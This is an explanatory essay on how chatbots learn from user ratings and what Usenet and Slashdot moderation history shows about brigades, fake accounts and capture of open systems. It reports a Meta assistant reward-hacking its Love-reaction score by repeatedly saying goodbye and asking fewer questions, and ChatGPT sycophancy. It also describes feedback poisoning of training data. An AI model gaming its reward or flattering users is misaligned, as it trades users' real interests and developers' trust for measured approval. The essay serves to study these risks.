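# Lessons from online community governance for models that learn from public feedback

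## How models learn from public feedback, and how open systems are captured

Online communities are websites and networks whose members supply the content by posting messages, writing encyclopedia articles, or voting stories up or down. Since the late 1970s, the people who run these communities have had to work out how to keep them useful when anyone can contribute and some contributors want to wreck or steer them. Moderation refers to the rules, software and habits they developed.

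Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face a version of the same problem. A language model gets most of its abilities by predicting text from an enormous body of writing. Its developer then adjusts it using human judgments of its responses, and some of those judgments come from the public as ratings, votes and emoji reactions. Records of which responses people liked or preferred are called preference data, and updating a model with feedback from its users is called learning from deployment. A model trained on misjudged responses can repeat the error to people who had no part in the original conversation, so the mistake can spread further than a single misjudged post on a forum.

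### From a click to a changed model

When someone presses the thumbs-up button on a chatbot's answer, the developer logs the click and much of its context. According to OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a ChatGPT answer can send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stores a rated conversation for up to five years and separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy, but it makes it hard for whoever trains on the rating to check how the same person rated other things, as a forum moderator routinely does with a suspicious account.

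The next step is filtering. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built fifteen successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters in chat. Meta first removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, then discards near-duplicate prompts. Finally, it applies quotas so that no character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% are opening exchanges. Meta set the per-character limit to keep the data varied, but it would also reduce the influence of a large group of users who all chatted with one character.

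If the recipe conversation survives, the thumbs-up becomes a label, in the simplest case a yes or no attached to a single response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's assistant, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled a million examples, oversampled so that a tenth had a Love reaction, and labelled the rest zero. A response with no reaction therefore counted as a negative example, although most users who didn't react had presumably just moved on.

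The alternative is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one somebody preferred. Because the prompt is the same for both, a pair gives better evidence of the quality of the answer. A thumbs-up on a single response doesn't produce a pair, so somebody has to generate a second response and ask for a choice. Meta relied chiefly on trained annotators to make these choices for its character models.

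### Turning choices into scores

No developer can ask a person to grade every response that a model writes during training. Instead the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a response. For pairs the usual basis is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is

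P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%.

Training runs this in reverse. It starts from the recorded choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most likely. If 73 people out of 100 preferred A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Now let 46 more votes arrive, all for B. The tally stands at 73 to 73 and the gap falls to zero. The formula has no term for who voted, so the result is the same whether those votes came from 46 people with different tastes or from one person with 46 accounts. (A real reward model computes its scores from the text with a neural network, so a single tally never fixes a single score, and the effect of one comparison spreads to similar responses.)

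Yes-or-no labels need a different kind of reward model. Han and colleagues trained a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a response would receive a Love reaction.

### Update and release

The chatbot itself changes only at the next stage, reinforcement learning. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company considers, and explains that their relative weights shape the chatbot's behavior. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added P[Love] at either 0.1 or 0.3.

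Direct preference training does not use a reward model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods in *LLM Hypnosis*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with a reference copy of the model as the baseline. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes single ratings, so it could use the recipe-seeker's click directly. Hillel and colleagues point out that, with either method, an ordinary user controls the prompt and the rating, while the model writes the response. The user therefore has less power than a Wikipedia editor, but still a good deal, because a prompt can ask for almost anything.

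Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automatic evaluations, has experienced staff talk to the model, and then tries it on a small number of users in an A/B test, where one group gets the new model and another keeps the old. The results it looks at include thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between ten model versions' average P[Love] scores on 10,000 fixed prompts and the Love reactions those versions got in live tests. They recommend using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release. The same sort of rating can therefore be used to train a model and then to help decide whether to release it, so a fault in the ratings has a fair chance of going unnoticed at both stages.

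### Ratings, reactions and repeated updates

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a rating that a user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is inferred from what people do next. Nie and colleagues recorded whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Han and colleagues call Love reactions implicit, but a person who holds down a message and picks a heart is rating it deliberately. Explicit ratings are easier to interpret and probably easier to fake. Implicit signals cover nearly everyone but are ambiguous, since a wrong answer can also lead people to keep typing.

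The number of times the developer updates the model also matters. In a single offline update, the developer collects a batch of feedback, trains on it and stops. Errors in the batch harm the model through only one update, and the batch remains unchanged for anyone who wants to inspect it. With repeated updates, each new model takes part in the conversations that produce the next batch, so a habit it has learned can influence the next round of feedback.

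Meta had a practical reason to repeat the process, because old preference data was not much use. One of its reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch but only 57.2% from October's, where guessing would score 50%.

Repetition also gave the team chances to catch mistakes. On user conversations, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. But in the live test, engagement depth (how much active users used it) fell by 2.9%, and emoji use had risen sharply. The team changed its annotation guidelines and data, later versions recovered, and Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning. The team caught the fault through a measurement from outside the reward model, but that measurement was engagement, which doesn't distinguish a conversation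 that did someone good from one that merely held their attention.

### Hostile, careless and honest contributors

People in quite different situations give bad feedback, and they are easy to lump together because their log entries look alike, each with a prompt, a response, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Hostile contributors take several familiar forms. A troll deliberately gives bad input or false ratings. A brigade is a group that coordinates its votes or posts to force an outcome. *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* (Seering, 2020) mentions organized groups that reported posts en masse to attack the people who wrote them. Fake accounts, which computer scientists call Sybils, let one party count as many people. Feedback poisoning is the use of false ratings to change what a model learns.

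This can destroy an open system. Seering gives the example of CommuniTree, a message board that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1978. Its creators opposed censorship and designed the software accordingly, so operators could not screen incoming messages and had trouble removing them afterwards. In 1982 Apple began supplying computers to schools in place of paying taxes, and teenagers found the board and filled its disk with obscenities. The operators had to purge the system almost daily, and CommuniTree shut down within a few months.

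Capture means that a minority gains lasting control over what an open system shows, keeps or learns, while the system keeps running and may look as open as before. On a forum, a small bloc might decide what reaches the front page. A model's answers might keep reflecting a small group's preferences long after the group has stopped rating anything.

Careless contributors click without reading or hit the wrong button, with no aim in mind. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of responses, then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on a single randomly chosen label per pair. On the unanimous pairs, both models scored about 71%, up from 67% before training. On the randomly chosen labels, both appeared to have learned almost nothing. Scattered errors therefore did little harm in training, where they tended to cancel out, but in testing they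 made progress very hard to see. Some of the disagreement was surely due to taste rather than carelessness, and Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

Honest contributors can do more damage than careless ones, because their errors all lean in the same direction. Users of Meta's assistant often gave a Love reaction as a friendly way to end a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. When Han and colleagues trained a model with the heavier weight on P[Love], Love reactions rose by 28%, but its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, the model asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and in some conversations it kept saying goodbye to a user who hadn't left. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in a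 way its designers did not intend.

The people who gave the hearts were all sincere. Nie and colleagues saw a related pattern in thumbs-up data. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and not to a clarifying question that made the final answer possible. Nie and colleagues therefore did not use these ratings directly for reinforcement learning, but only as an extra score when selecting example responses to train on. Such ratings can also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI suspects this happened with a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

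More ratings help against carelessness. They help against a brigade only if honest ratings grow faster than the brigade does. Otherwise, somebody has to find the brigade's accounts and discount their ratings. Neither approach would have fixed the goodbyes, because there was no account to ban and the hearts measured the wrong thing, however many were collected.

### What moderation consists of

Forums had all of these people before chatbots did. In *The Virtues of Moderation*, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2015) defines moderation as all the arrangements that help a community cooperate and limit abuse. He sorts the techniques into four categories. *Excluding* keeps people out. *Pricing* requires money or effort to participate, and he notes that even a one-time $5 registration fee deters casual troublemakers. *Organizing* changes what reaches readers, by deleting, editing, labelling, filtering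 or adding up votes. *Norm-setting* gets members to share a sense of how to behave. He considers it both the most important task and the hardest, since moderators can influence norms but can't dictate them.

Software or people can apply each technique, openly or in secret, before or after a contribution appears. A central authority can make the decisions, or many ordinary users can share them, which is called distributed moderation. The news site Slashdot went far toward distributed moderation by rationing users' votes and letting users vote on those votes. Meta's data filters are near the opposite end, since they are largely automatic, act before training, and are controlled by the company alone.

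Grimmelmann thinks all of these measures have drawbacks. Secrecy keeps spammers from learning how to evade a filter, but it also keeps innocent people from finding out why the filter caught them. Excluding the heaviest users saves money but loses their contributions. He doubts that a community could eliminate abuse without destroying what makes it worthwhile, so the realistic aim is to limit abuse without sacrificing too much.

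He opens with the *Los Angeles Times*, which in June 2005 put an editorial about the Iraq War online and invited any reader to rewrite it. Readers fought over whether the piece should be for or against the war, then trolls began posting pornography, and the newspaper shut the page down in less than 48 hours. Wikipedia was just as open, and at four years old it was thriving. The newspaper had copied Wikipedia's software but not the arrangements that made it safe to use. A developer who borrows a voting rule or an undo button from a forum could make the same mistake, so it is important to know what each of these mechanisms relied on to work.

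## Usenet: open posting with no power to exclude

Usenet was a worldwide discussion system that began in 1979, when graduate students Tom Truscott, Jim Ellis and Steve Bellovin linked computers at Duke University and the University of North Carolina. Users posted messages to newsgroups, each devoted to one topic, such as rec.pets.cats. The sociologists Kollock and Smith (1994) report in *Managing the Virtual Commons* that by January 1994 about 4,500 newsgroups were in wide circulation and roughly two million people took part. Nobody owned the system, and almost anyone who could reach it could post to almost any group.

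### How a post spread

Usenet copied each message to every server that carried the newsgroup, whereas a website keeps its pages on a host computer for readers to fetch. A post went first to the author's local server, which periodically contacted neighboring servers, originally by telephone, to exchange new messages. Those servers did the same with their own neighbors, and the post could spread around the world within days. Ford (2026), in *UseNet and Democratization*, notes that messages traveled by many overlapping routes, so no government or company could easily stop a message. To join, a server needed only one existing server willing to exchange messages with it.

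This also made posts hard to remove, because once a post had spread, many separately owned machines each held a copy. A server's administrator could choose which newsgroups to carry but had no authority over other servers. The legal scholar Froomkin (2003) explains in *Habermas@Discourse.Net* that a newsgroup needed wide distribution to be useful, so administrators had to agree roughly on what to carry, although they had little contact with each other. For years, a few large sites that paid the long-distance telephone charges had most of the influence over that agreement. Their critics called them the "backbone cabal."

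When the cabal refused newsgroups about sex and recreational drugs, Brian Reid and John Gilmore created a separate hierarchy, alt.*, in which anyone could start a group without a vote. Enough sites carried it to make it permanent. Ford counts this as a success for self-government, but points out that people could later get around every other rule in much the same way.

### Killfiles and moderators

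Readers could add anyone to a killfile, a list of senders whose posts their own software would hide. They needed nobody's permission, and a person blocked by mistake lost only one reader. But other people kept replying to the hidden posts, so the reader still saw the argument. Killfiles were even less useful against advertising, because by the time readers knew whom to block, they had already downloaded the advertisement, sometimes at their own expense. Less technical users often didn't know that killfiles existed.

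A killfile hid unwanted posts from the reader who set it up, but didn't change the newsgroup for anyone else. Kollock and Smith suggested a "community kill file" that would let members vote to stop someone from posting to their group, but Usenet had no such tool. Personal killfiles wouldn't protect the users of a model that learns from public feedback, because they all use the same trained model.

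In moderated newsgroups, a moderator had to approve each post before it appeared, which kept out most abuse and a lot of tedium. But a volunteer had to read everything, and most newsgroups either couldn't find one or didn't want to give anyone that much control.

### Usenet as a shared resource

Kollock and Smith asked why Usenet worked as well as it did. They treated it as a commons, a resource that many people share and each has a reason to overuse. The resource was bandwidth, meaning both the machines' capacity to carry messages and people's capacity to read them. Someone who posted a long rant to twenty newsgroups got all the benefit, while almost all the burden fell on others.

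The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had studied communities that managed forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, and identified design principles that the successful ones had in common. Kollock and Smith checked Usenet against seven of these principles.

| Ostrom's principle | What Kollock and Smith found on Usenet |
|---|---|
| Clear group boundaries | Mostly missing. Nearly every newsgroup was open to anyone, and membership kept changing. |
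| Rules that suit local conditions | Partly met. Many newsgroups wrote their own lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), but some had none and many newcomers didn't read them. |
| Members can help change the rules | Partly met. Members wrote the FAQs, though sometimes one person did it alone. |
| Outside authorities respect the group's rules | Largely met. Governments seldom interfered. |
| Members monitor each other | Met, at very little cost. Everyone could see every post, usually with the sender's address. |
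| Graduated sanctions | Weak. Members could complain, mock or insult. An institution could close someone's account, but this was rare and the person could often find another way in. |
| Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Missing. Quarrels tended to end when people were exhausted. |

The lack of boundaries did the most damage because it weakened other things on the list. People behave better when they expect to meet again, since they have a reputation to protect. Someone passing through, or able to return under another address, had much less to lose. Kollock and Smith also warn that letting everyone help write the rules can produce bad ones when many participants know or care little about the group.

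Usenet's strength was monitoring. Everyone could see who had broken a rule, but nobody could do much about it. This may have been worse than it sounds, because many people follow rules only as long as they believe that others do, and on Usenet they could watch others break them and get away with it. (Chatbot users can't see each other's ratings, so the developer has to do all the monitoring.)

According to Ford's summary of the same analysis, Usenet worked because its groups were small enough for regulars to recognize one another. Kollock and Smith were more optimistic about size, arguing that large groups could cooperate more easily online than elsewhere because a message to a thousand people took no more effort than a message to one, and everyone's conduct was visible. They finished their paper in January 1994, just before Usenet faced a much harder test.

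### Eternal September

Every September a new class of university students got access to Usenet. They posted in the wrong places and asked questions that the FAQs answered, and the regulars corrected them. By October most of the students had learned how to behave. The regulars could keep up because they greatly outnumbered the students and had the rest of the year to recover.

Then commercial services began to offer Usenet to the general public. America Online started a trial in September 1993, by Ford's account, and opened Usenet to all its subscribers in March 1994. Newcomers arrived every day, and veterans called the period "Eternal September," or the September that never ended. The joke came out of complaints in January 1994 about customers of a different service, Delphi, though America Online usually gets the blame. Most America Online subscribers still had no access at that time.

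These newcomers meant no harm. They needed the same correction that students had always needed, but there were too many of them for the regulars to correct. Killfiles didn't help, because thousands of different people were each making a first mistake. Ford thinks the share of participants who had read the FAQs fell toward zero, although he gives no count. A community can survive a large surge of newcomers, as one on Reddit later did with the help of active moderators.

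### The Green Card spam

On April 12, 1994, Laurence Canter, a lawyer in Arizona, ran a program that posted an advertisement to about 6,000 newsgroups. Canter and his partner, Martha Siegel, offered to help people enter the US government's green card lottery, which people could enter by themselves for free.

Usenet already let people cross-post a message to several newsgroups. A server stored a single copy of the message, and most software hid it from anyone who had already read it in another group. Canter's program instead posted a separate copy to each newsgroup, so servers had to store all the copies and readers saw the advertisement again in every group they opened.

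Froomkin reports that Canter and Siegel received 20,000 emails of complaint, and that the traffic crashed their internet provider's computers more than fifteen times. The provider closed their account, and so did a second provider after Canter promised on television to advertise that way again. The lawyers said the advertisement had brought in about 1,000 clients and $100,000, and they wrote a book telling other people how to copy them.

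Usenet's usual punishments worked only if the offender cared about the group's opinion. The newcomers of Eternal September mostly wanted to fit in and needed someone to explain how. Canter and Siegel soon knew that other users disapproved of them, but this made no difference because they were making money.

### Cancel messages and the Usenet Death Penalty

Usenet users did have one way to delete a post everywhere, which was to send a cancel message instructing each server to remove it. Cancel messages were meant to let authors withdraw their own mistakes, but they carried no proof of who had sent them. Anyone could put the original author's name on one, and most servers would delete the post.

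When Canter and Siegel posted their advertisement again in June 1994, a Norwegian programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, wrote a program that forged a cancel message for each copy. He said the program took about a minute to write. Ford calls it the first cancelbot, though a microbiology professor, Richard Depew, had already used one to remove anonymous posts from science newsgroups.

An anonymous volunteer known as Cancelmoose soon began cancelling spam regularly. Cancelmoose announced each cancellation publicly and invited objections, but hardly anyone objected. People discussing these cancellations settled on a rule of thumb that more than twenty separate copies of a message counted as spam. The rule didn't depend on what the message was about, so volunteers could enforce it without seeming to censor opinions.

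Automatic cancellation was also easy to evade. Someone using the name Serdar Argic flooded a few newsgroups with claims that Armenians had committed genocide against Turks, the reverse of what most historians believe. The posts apparently came from a program that searched for the word "Turkey," and it once replied at length to a joke about Christmas leftovers. Nobody set up a cancelbot for the posts because they appeared in fewer than twenty newsgroups and were not exact copies. Argic also seemed to control the computer that sent them, and UUNET, the large provider that connected it, considered itself obliged to serve every customer.

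Usenet administrators eventually fixed the forgery problem for commands that created or deleted newsgroups. Each major hierarchy had an authorized sender who signed these commands with a cryptographic key, and most servers ignored the rest. Doing the same for cancel messages would have required a key for every user and a way for every server to check them all.

Volunteers could also punish a whole internet provider that tolerated spammers. Under the Usenet Death Penalty, they canceled all of the provider's posts, or operators of other servers refused to pass those posts along. Anyone could propose the penalty for discussion. If the participants broadly agreed, they usually warned the provider and gave it five business days to change its policies.

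The penalty could work within days. Volunteers imposed it on UUNET on August 1, 1997, and lifted it on August 6, after spam from the company had fallen. UUNET's executives called the campaign "digital terrorism" and insisted they had been planning to act anyway. CompuServe, another large provider, held out for one day that November. These companies had ordinary customers to lose, which gave the volunteers leverage they never had over Canter and Siegel.

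The main objection to the penalty was that these same customers, most of whom had never sent any spam, lost the ability to post because of what other people had done. Froomkin adds that the volunteers who ran the penalty were self-appointed. Their opponents could also forge cancel messages, and when the volunteers announced that the action against UUNET was over, opponents canceled the announcement.

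### Voting on new newsgroups

Usenet had one formal way to make collective decisions, a vote by email on whether to create a newsgroup in the main hierarchies. The person proposing it first wrote a charter and put it up for discussion. A neutral volunteer then collected votes for 21 to 31 days. If *Y* is the number of yes votes and *N* the number of no votes, the proposal passed when both of these were true:

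Y − N ≥ 100 and Y / (Y + N) ≥ 2/3

No server had to accept the result, but most administrators had set their servers to create newsgroups only on the instructions of David Lawrence, who ran the process. A failed proposal therefore usually produced no newsgroup.

A typical vote was small. The group rec.music.hip-hop, for example, passed by 239 to 44 (Dippold, 1995). The vote was meant to show whether enough people would read the group, and a standard notice to voters explained that recruiting uninterested people defeated this purpose. Vote-takers published every voter's address and choice so that others could check for fraud.

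People bent the voting rules from early on. Wolfe (1989) defended votes for a software newsgroup by citing documentation that let a proposer count a mailing list as a block of yes votes if its members generally agreed. Proposers originally found their own vote-takers, but this practice ended after one proposer apparently counted the votes himself under a false name.

In early 1996 Milton Kleim, a neo-Nazi activist, proposed a newsgroup named rec.music.white-power. Harvard student columnist Goldbrenner reported in *News for Nazis* that Kleim had advertised the vote only in political newsgroups, not musical ones, and had offered no evidence that people wanted to discuss the music. Opponents spread a chain letter with instructions for voting no. Borchert (1997) complained in *Kettenbriefe* that the letter was still going around a year after the result.

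The proposal lost by 33,033 votes to 592, according to Borchert. The Workers Solidarity Movement's *Computer users foil fascists* (1996) also reports 592 yes votes and puts the no votes at over 33,000. About 119 times as many people voted as in the hip-hop ballot.

The proposal lost in a landslide, but under the rules its 592 yes votes would have been enough to pass it against as many as 296 no votes. The hip-hop group had drawn only 44 no votes, so a few hundred organized supporters could have won a ballot with normal turnout. According to *National Public Radio covers rec.music.white-power vote*, a discussion that Allbery (1996) took part in, Kleim had hoped for at least 300 votes "just from our people." Another participant said that most of his friends had voted yes because they opposed censorship. The opponents won by recruiting even more voters, and neither total was a good measure of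 how many people wanted to talk about the music.

Lawrence told NPR's *Internet Vote* (1996) that there had been earlier campaigns like this one and that it wouldn't be the biggest he had seen. Participants in Allbery's discussion mentioned a vote on a Kashmir group that drew an estimated 20,000 votes, and a Macedonia vote in which opponents had set up a computer just to collect "no" votes. If the Kashmir estimate is about right, Lawrence's prediction was wrong.

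After losing the vote, Kleim (1996) said in *Statement Regarding rec.music.white-power* that he had expected defeat, and claimed to have achieved his other aims of getting publicity and identifying his opponents. People who lose votes often say such things, but he did get publicity, and the practice of publishing every voter's address may well have helped anyone who wanted a list of enemies.

Most votes did not involve such armies. Paolillo and Heald (2002), in *Democratic participation in the discursive management of Usenet*, studied votes from 1989 onward in the comp hierarchy, which covered computing. They expected to find factions but found that people had individual voting patterns. Some patterns based on shared interests appeared in a broader analysis, but these seemed to reflect individuals who voted often.

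That is good evidence that factions didn't run the computing newsgroups. It is weaker evidence about brigades in general, because computing attracted less political passion than Kashmir or Macedonia. A chain letter can also bring in thousands of people who vote once and never return, and researchers looking for lasting factions would miss them. Paolillo and Heald conclude that the system, which was designed to gauge interest, may have measured what the electorate wanted poorly.

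### Why Usenet declined

Ford argues that spam was the decisive cause of Usenet's decline, though he acknowledges that this view is personal and possibly biased. He thinks the Green Card advertisement showed everyone that posting to the whole network cost nothing. More spam followed, and readers had to work harder each year to find anything worthwhile. They left for mailing lists and then for commercial websites. He notes that the number of books published with "UseNet" in the title peaked in 1995, the year after the Green Card spam.

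Part of this is well supported. Froomkin describes entire newsgroups that spam had made unusable, and servers that kept messages for less time because spam was filling their disks. *An empirical exploration of mass interaction system dynamics* (2002) examined 2.65 million messages from 600 newsgroups and found that the ways people coped with information overload visibly affected discussions. But sincere newcomers can overload a newsgroup too, so this result doesn't show that spam mattered more than Eternal September.

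Ford quickly dismisses most of the alternative explanations for Usenet's decline. He reasonably argues that Usenet can't have been too slow, because mailing lists were no faster and they prospered. He also rules out technical limits, and the network was indeed still carrying about 500 gigabytes a day in 2002. His case against competition from the Web is weaker. He says the Web was still tiny in 1994, but by his own account people moved to web forums and commercial platforms in the late 1990s and 2000s, when it was no longer tiny. The book titles don't settle the matter either, since publishers may have switched to books about the Web.

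Mailing lists ran on email, and by 2003 Froomkin thought that email spam probably dwarfed Usenet spam. People kept using the lists anyway, which is a problem for the claim that spam was decisive. The important difference, which Ford himself emphasizes, was that a mailing list had a list of members and often a moderator, so somebody could control who posted. Spam was probably Usenet's heaviest burden, but the evidence better fits the view that Usenet declined because nobody could keep anyone out. That left it exposed to both spammers and well-meaning newcomers, and gave readers a good reason to leave once other places offered more protection.

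## Slashdot: rationed votes and votes on the votes

Slashdot is a technology news site that Rob Malda and Jeff Bates founded in September 1997. Its editors chose about two dozen stories a day, and readers discussed each one in the comments below it. As on Usenet, anyone could post, even without an account. But Slashdot had an owner and a single database, so its operators could decide who could rate other people's posts and how many ratings each person could give.

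*The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013) describes how people wrote programs that flooded Slashdot's comments with junk. In January 1998 Malda warned readers that he might have to remove the comment sections. That September he asked 25 regular contributors to add points to good comments and subtract them from bad ones. In March 1999, as the number of comments kept rising, he invited 400 more people whose own comments had scored well.

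In *Slashdot Moderation*, Malda, writing under his site name CmdrTaco (1999), recalls having to remove several dozen of the new moderators almost at once for abusing their votes. He could monitor 25 people but not 400, so when he opened moderation to most regular readers, he gave each of them only a few votes.

### How a comment got its score

Every comment had a score between −1 and +5. Comments from people without an account started at 0, and those from logged-in users normally started at +1. The starting score also depended on the writer's karma, a running total based mainly on how moderators had rated their earlier comments. According to O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*, part of a manual for Slashdot's software, karma ranged by default from −25 to 50, and writers with more than 25 could start at +2. Writers with very bad karma started at 0 or −1.

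Slashdot capped karma so that nobody could build up enough to become immune to down-votes. It later replaced the number with a word, such as "Good" or "Terrible," because people were treating it like a video game score. A "Funny" vote raised a comment's score but not its writer's karma.

Moderating worked like jury duty. The software chose moderators from logged-in users who had positive karma and read the site about as often as the average member, excluding the newest few thousand accounts. Each moderator got five points to use within three days, and labeling a comment used one point. Labels such as "Insightful" and "Informative" added 1 to the comment's score, while labels such as "Troll" and "Offtopic" subtracted 1.

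Points expired quickly so that moderators couldn't save them for a discussion in which they wanted to push an opinion. Moderators also couldn't vote and post in the same discussion, or get their points back by posting there later. Slashdot's FAQ explains the rule against recovering points with an imaginary user, Naughty Bob, who votes in a discussion, waits two days, posts a comment there to get his points back, and repeats this forever. Malda knew five points were too few for a good moderator to sort out a whole discussion, but he said he would still rather see a hundred comments unrated than a hundred rated by "some jerk with an axe to grind."

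Readers chose a threshold, and the site hid comments that scored below it. Anyone who set the threshold to −1 could read everything, because the editors didn't delete comments for their content. The editors had unlimited moderation points, which they used largely against floods of junk comments. One person could post dozens, and burying them all would have used up the points of many ordinary moderators.

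In September 1999 Slashdot added meta-moderation, in which users judged the moderators' votes. Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation* says the oldest 92.5% of accounts are eligible. A meta-moderator saw a random selection of votes, each with the comment and the label the moderator had given it, and marked each vote fair or unfair. Moderators with too many votes marked unfair could lose karma and drop out of the pool. Stevenson adds that the software came to ignore meta-moderators whose judgments were too one-sided, such as those who called every vote unfair.

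### One comment's path

Suppose a user with ordinary karma spots a mistake in a story in 2003. Two hours after the story appears, she explains the mistake in a reply to another user's comment. Her reply starts at +1. The default display shows top-level comments with a score of at least +1, but replies need at least +4, so most readers won't see hers unless they click to reveal it.

A moderator who dislikes her point labels her reply "Troll," and its score drops to 0. Slashdot advised moderators to read at a low threshold but didn't require it, and those who filter at +1 can no longer see the reply. It now needs four up-votes to reach +4.

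Later, meta-moderators judge the "Troll" vote unfair. The moderator may lose some karma, but the reply's score stays at 0 until another moderator finds it and votes it up. In the logs described below, another moderator did this after 32% of unfair down-votes on comments at 0.

The same comment could have done much better if a writer with high karma had posted it ten minutes after the story appeared, starting a new thread. It would have begun at +2 and needed only two up-votes. The unfair "Troll" vote would have left it at +1, where everyone using the default settings could still see it and moderators could easily correct the mistake.

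### Two months of votes

Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analyzed Slashdot's logs from May 31 to July 30, 2003. In that time, users posted 489,948 comments, moderators cast 293,608 votes, and meta-moderators judged votes 1,576,937 times, or more than five times for every vote cast.

Rationing votes spread the work widely. During the study, 24,069 people moderated, and half of them cast seven votes or fewer. Apart from paid staff, nobody cast more than 164. Nearly 8,000 of the moderators posted no comments during that time, which means much of the judging came from people who otherwise only read the site.

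Meta-moderators agreed with 92% of the votes they checked. They agreed with 94% of up-votes but only 77% of down-votes, and the overall figure mostly reflects up-votes because they made up 79% of all votes. Only 453 moderators, about 2% of the pool, had more than half of their votes judged unfair.

Slashdot published a similar comparison for its editors in April 2003. Meta-moderators approved 83.6% of the editors' down-votes and 79.1% of everyone else's. The editors may not have had better judgment, because they used many of their down-votes on floods of obvious junk.

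Rationing also made it harder for a brigade to take over, since a group couldn't just turn up and vote, as Milton Kleim's supporters had on Usenet. *Follow the (Slash) dot* (Lampe and Johnston, 2005) reports that in one week of September 2004 about 67,000 users were eligible to moderate and the software selected roughly 5,000 a day. If selection was random, a group with 100 eligible accounts could expect about seven to be chosen on a given day, with about 37 points among them, enough to lift a dozen ordinary comments from +1 to +4. But the group would first have had to spend months making its accounts eligible, and it couldn't choose the day its members got their points.

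### Comments that moderators missed

Moderators voted on only 28% of comments, and nearly half of those got only one vote. A shortage of points probably doesn't explain this. Five thousand moderators a day would have had 25,000 points, while the 2003 logs contain about 4,800 votes a day. The figures are more than a year apart, but if they are roughly comparable, moderators let about four out of five points expire.

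Good comments also took a long time to rise. On a typical story, half of the comments had arrived within 174 minutes. More than 40% of the comments that reached +4 took longer than that to get there, so many readers had already left. Moderators were much quicker with bad comments. Half of those they pushed down to 0 or −1 got there within 28 minutes, compared with 148 minutes for comments that reached +4. The gap is partly because a single vote can lower an ordinary comment to 0, while raising it to +4 takes three.

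Whether a comment got any vote at all depended heavily on where it stood and when it arrived.

| Type of comment | Share that received a vote |
|---|---|
| Started at +2 | 30% |
| Started at +1 | 29% |
| Started at 0 | 25% |
| Started at −1 | 9% |
| Opened a new thread | 48% |
| Replied to another comment | 22% |
| Among the first fifth on a story | 59% |
| In the middle of the discussion | 25% |
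| Among the last fifth on a story | 7% |

Late comments, replies and comments with low starting scores got fewer votes even after Lampe and Resnick adjusted for the writer's karma, the length of the comment and whether the writer was anonymous. Late comments may still be worse in ways these measures miss, since they often repeat what other people have already written. Lampe and Resnick therefore also looked at how long comments waited for a first vote, counting only those that eventually received one. The median wait was 46 minutes for comments that opened threads and 120 minutes for replies. It was 22 minutes for early comments and 288 minutes for late ones.

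This test is less convincing for starting scores than they suggest. They write that comments with higher starting scores got their first vote sooner, but their figures show the opposite, with times rising from 37 minutes for comments starting at −1 to 108 minutes for those starting at +2. Either the table or the text must be wrong.

Lampe and Resnick have better evidence about low scores from mistakes that nobody corrected. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators considered a vote unfair, another moderator reversed it 34% of the time if it was an up-vote and 40% if it was a down-vote. The chance of a correction rose with the comment's score, from 25% at −1 to 57% at +4, so the comments that most needed a second opinion were the least likely to get one. They call this problem premature negative consensus, in which an early down-vote deters the people who might have corrected it.

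Lampe and Resnick give two possible reasons for it. Moderators may not see low-scoring comments, or they may see them and let the existing score influence their own opinion. If moderators don't see them, Slashdot could direct them to neglected comments. If the score is influencing them, Slashdot would have to hide it. Lampe and Resnick couldn't tell from their logs which was happening, but thought they might be able to with records of what moderators had read and a separate assessment of the score each comment deserved. Researchers later studied the question on other sites by assigning early votes at random.

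They proposed showing moderators a list of new and recently rated comments. Once enough moderators had looked at a comment without changing its score, the software would treat the score as correct. Slashdot's real system couldn't infer this, because a comment still at +1 might have been considered average by twenty moderators or opened by nobody. Messages without a heart in Meta's assistant were ambiguous in the same way.

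Some users learned to exploit the advantage early comments had. In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, a blogger describes reviving an unused account from 1998 and paying $5 for a subscription that showed him stories a few minutes early. He used the time to write some of the first comments, often by searching for a few relevant links. Six of his seven comments reached +5 and the other reached +4, and in 48 hours his karma went from neutral to excellent. Seven comments with nothing to compare them to don't prove much, and useful links may have deserved their votes. But with very little effort, he gained a reputation that would raise the starting score of everything he wrote afterward.

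### What new members learned from their scores

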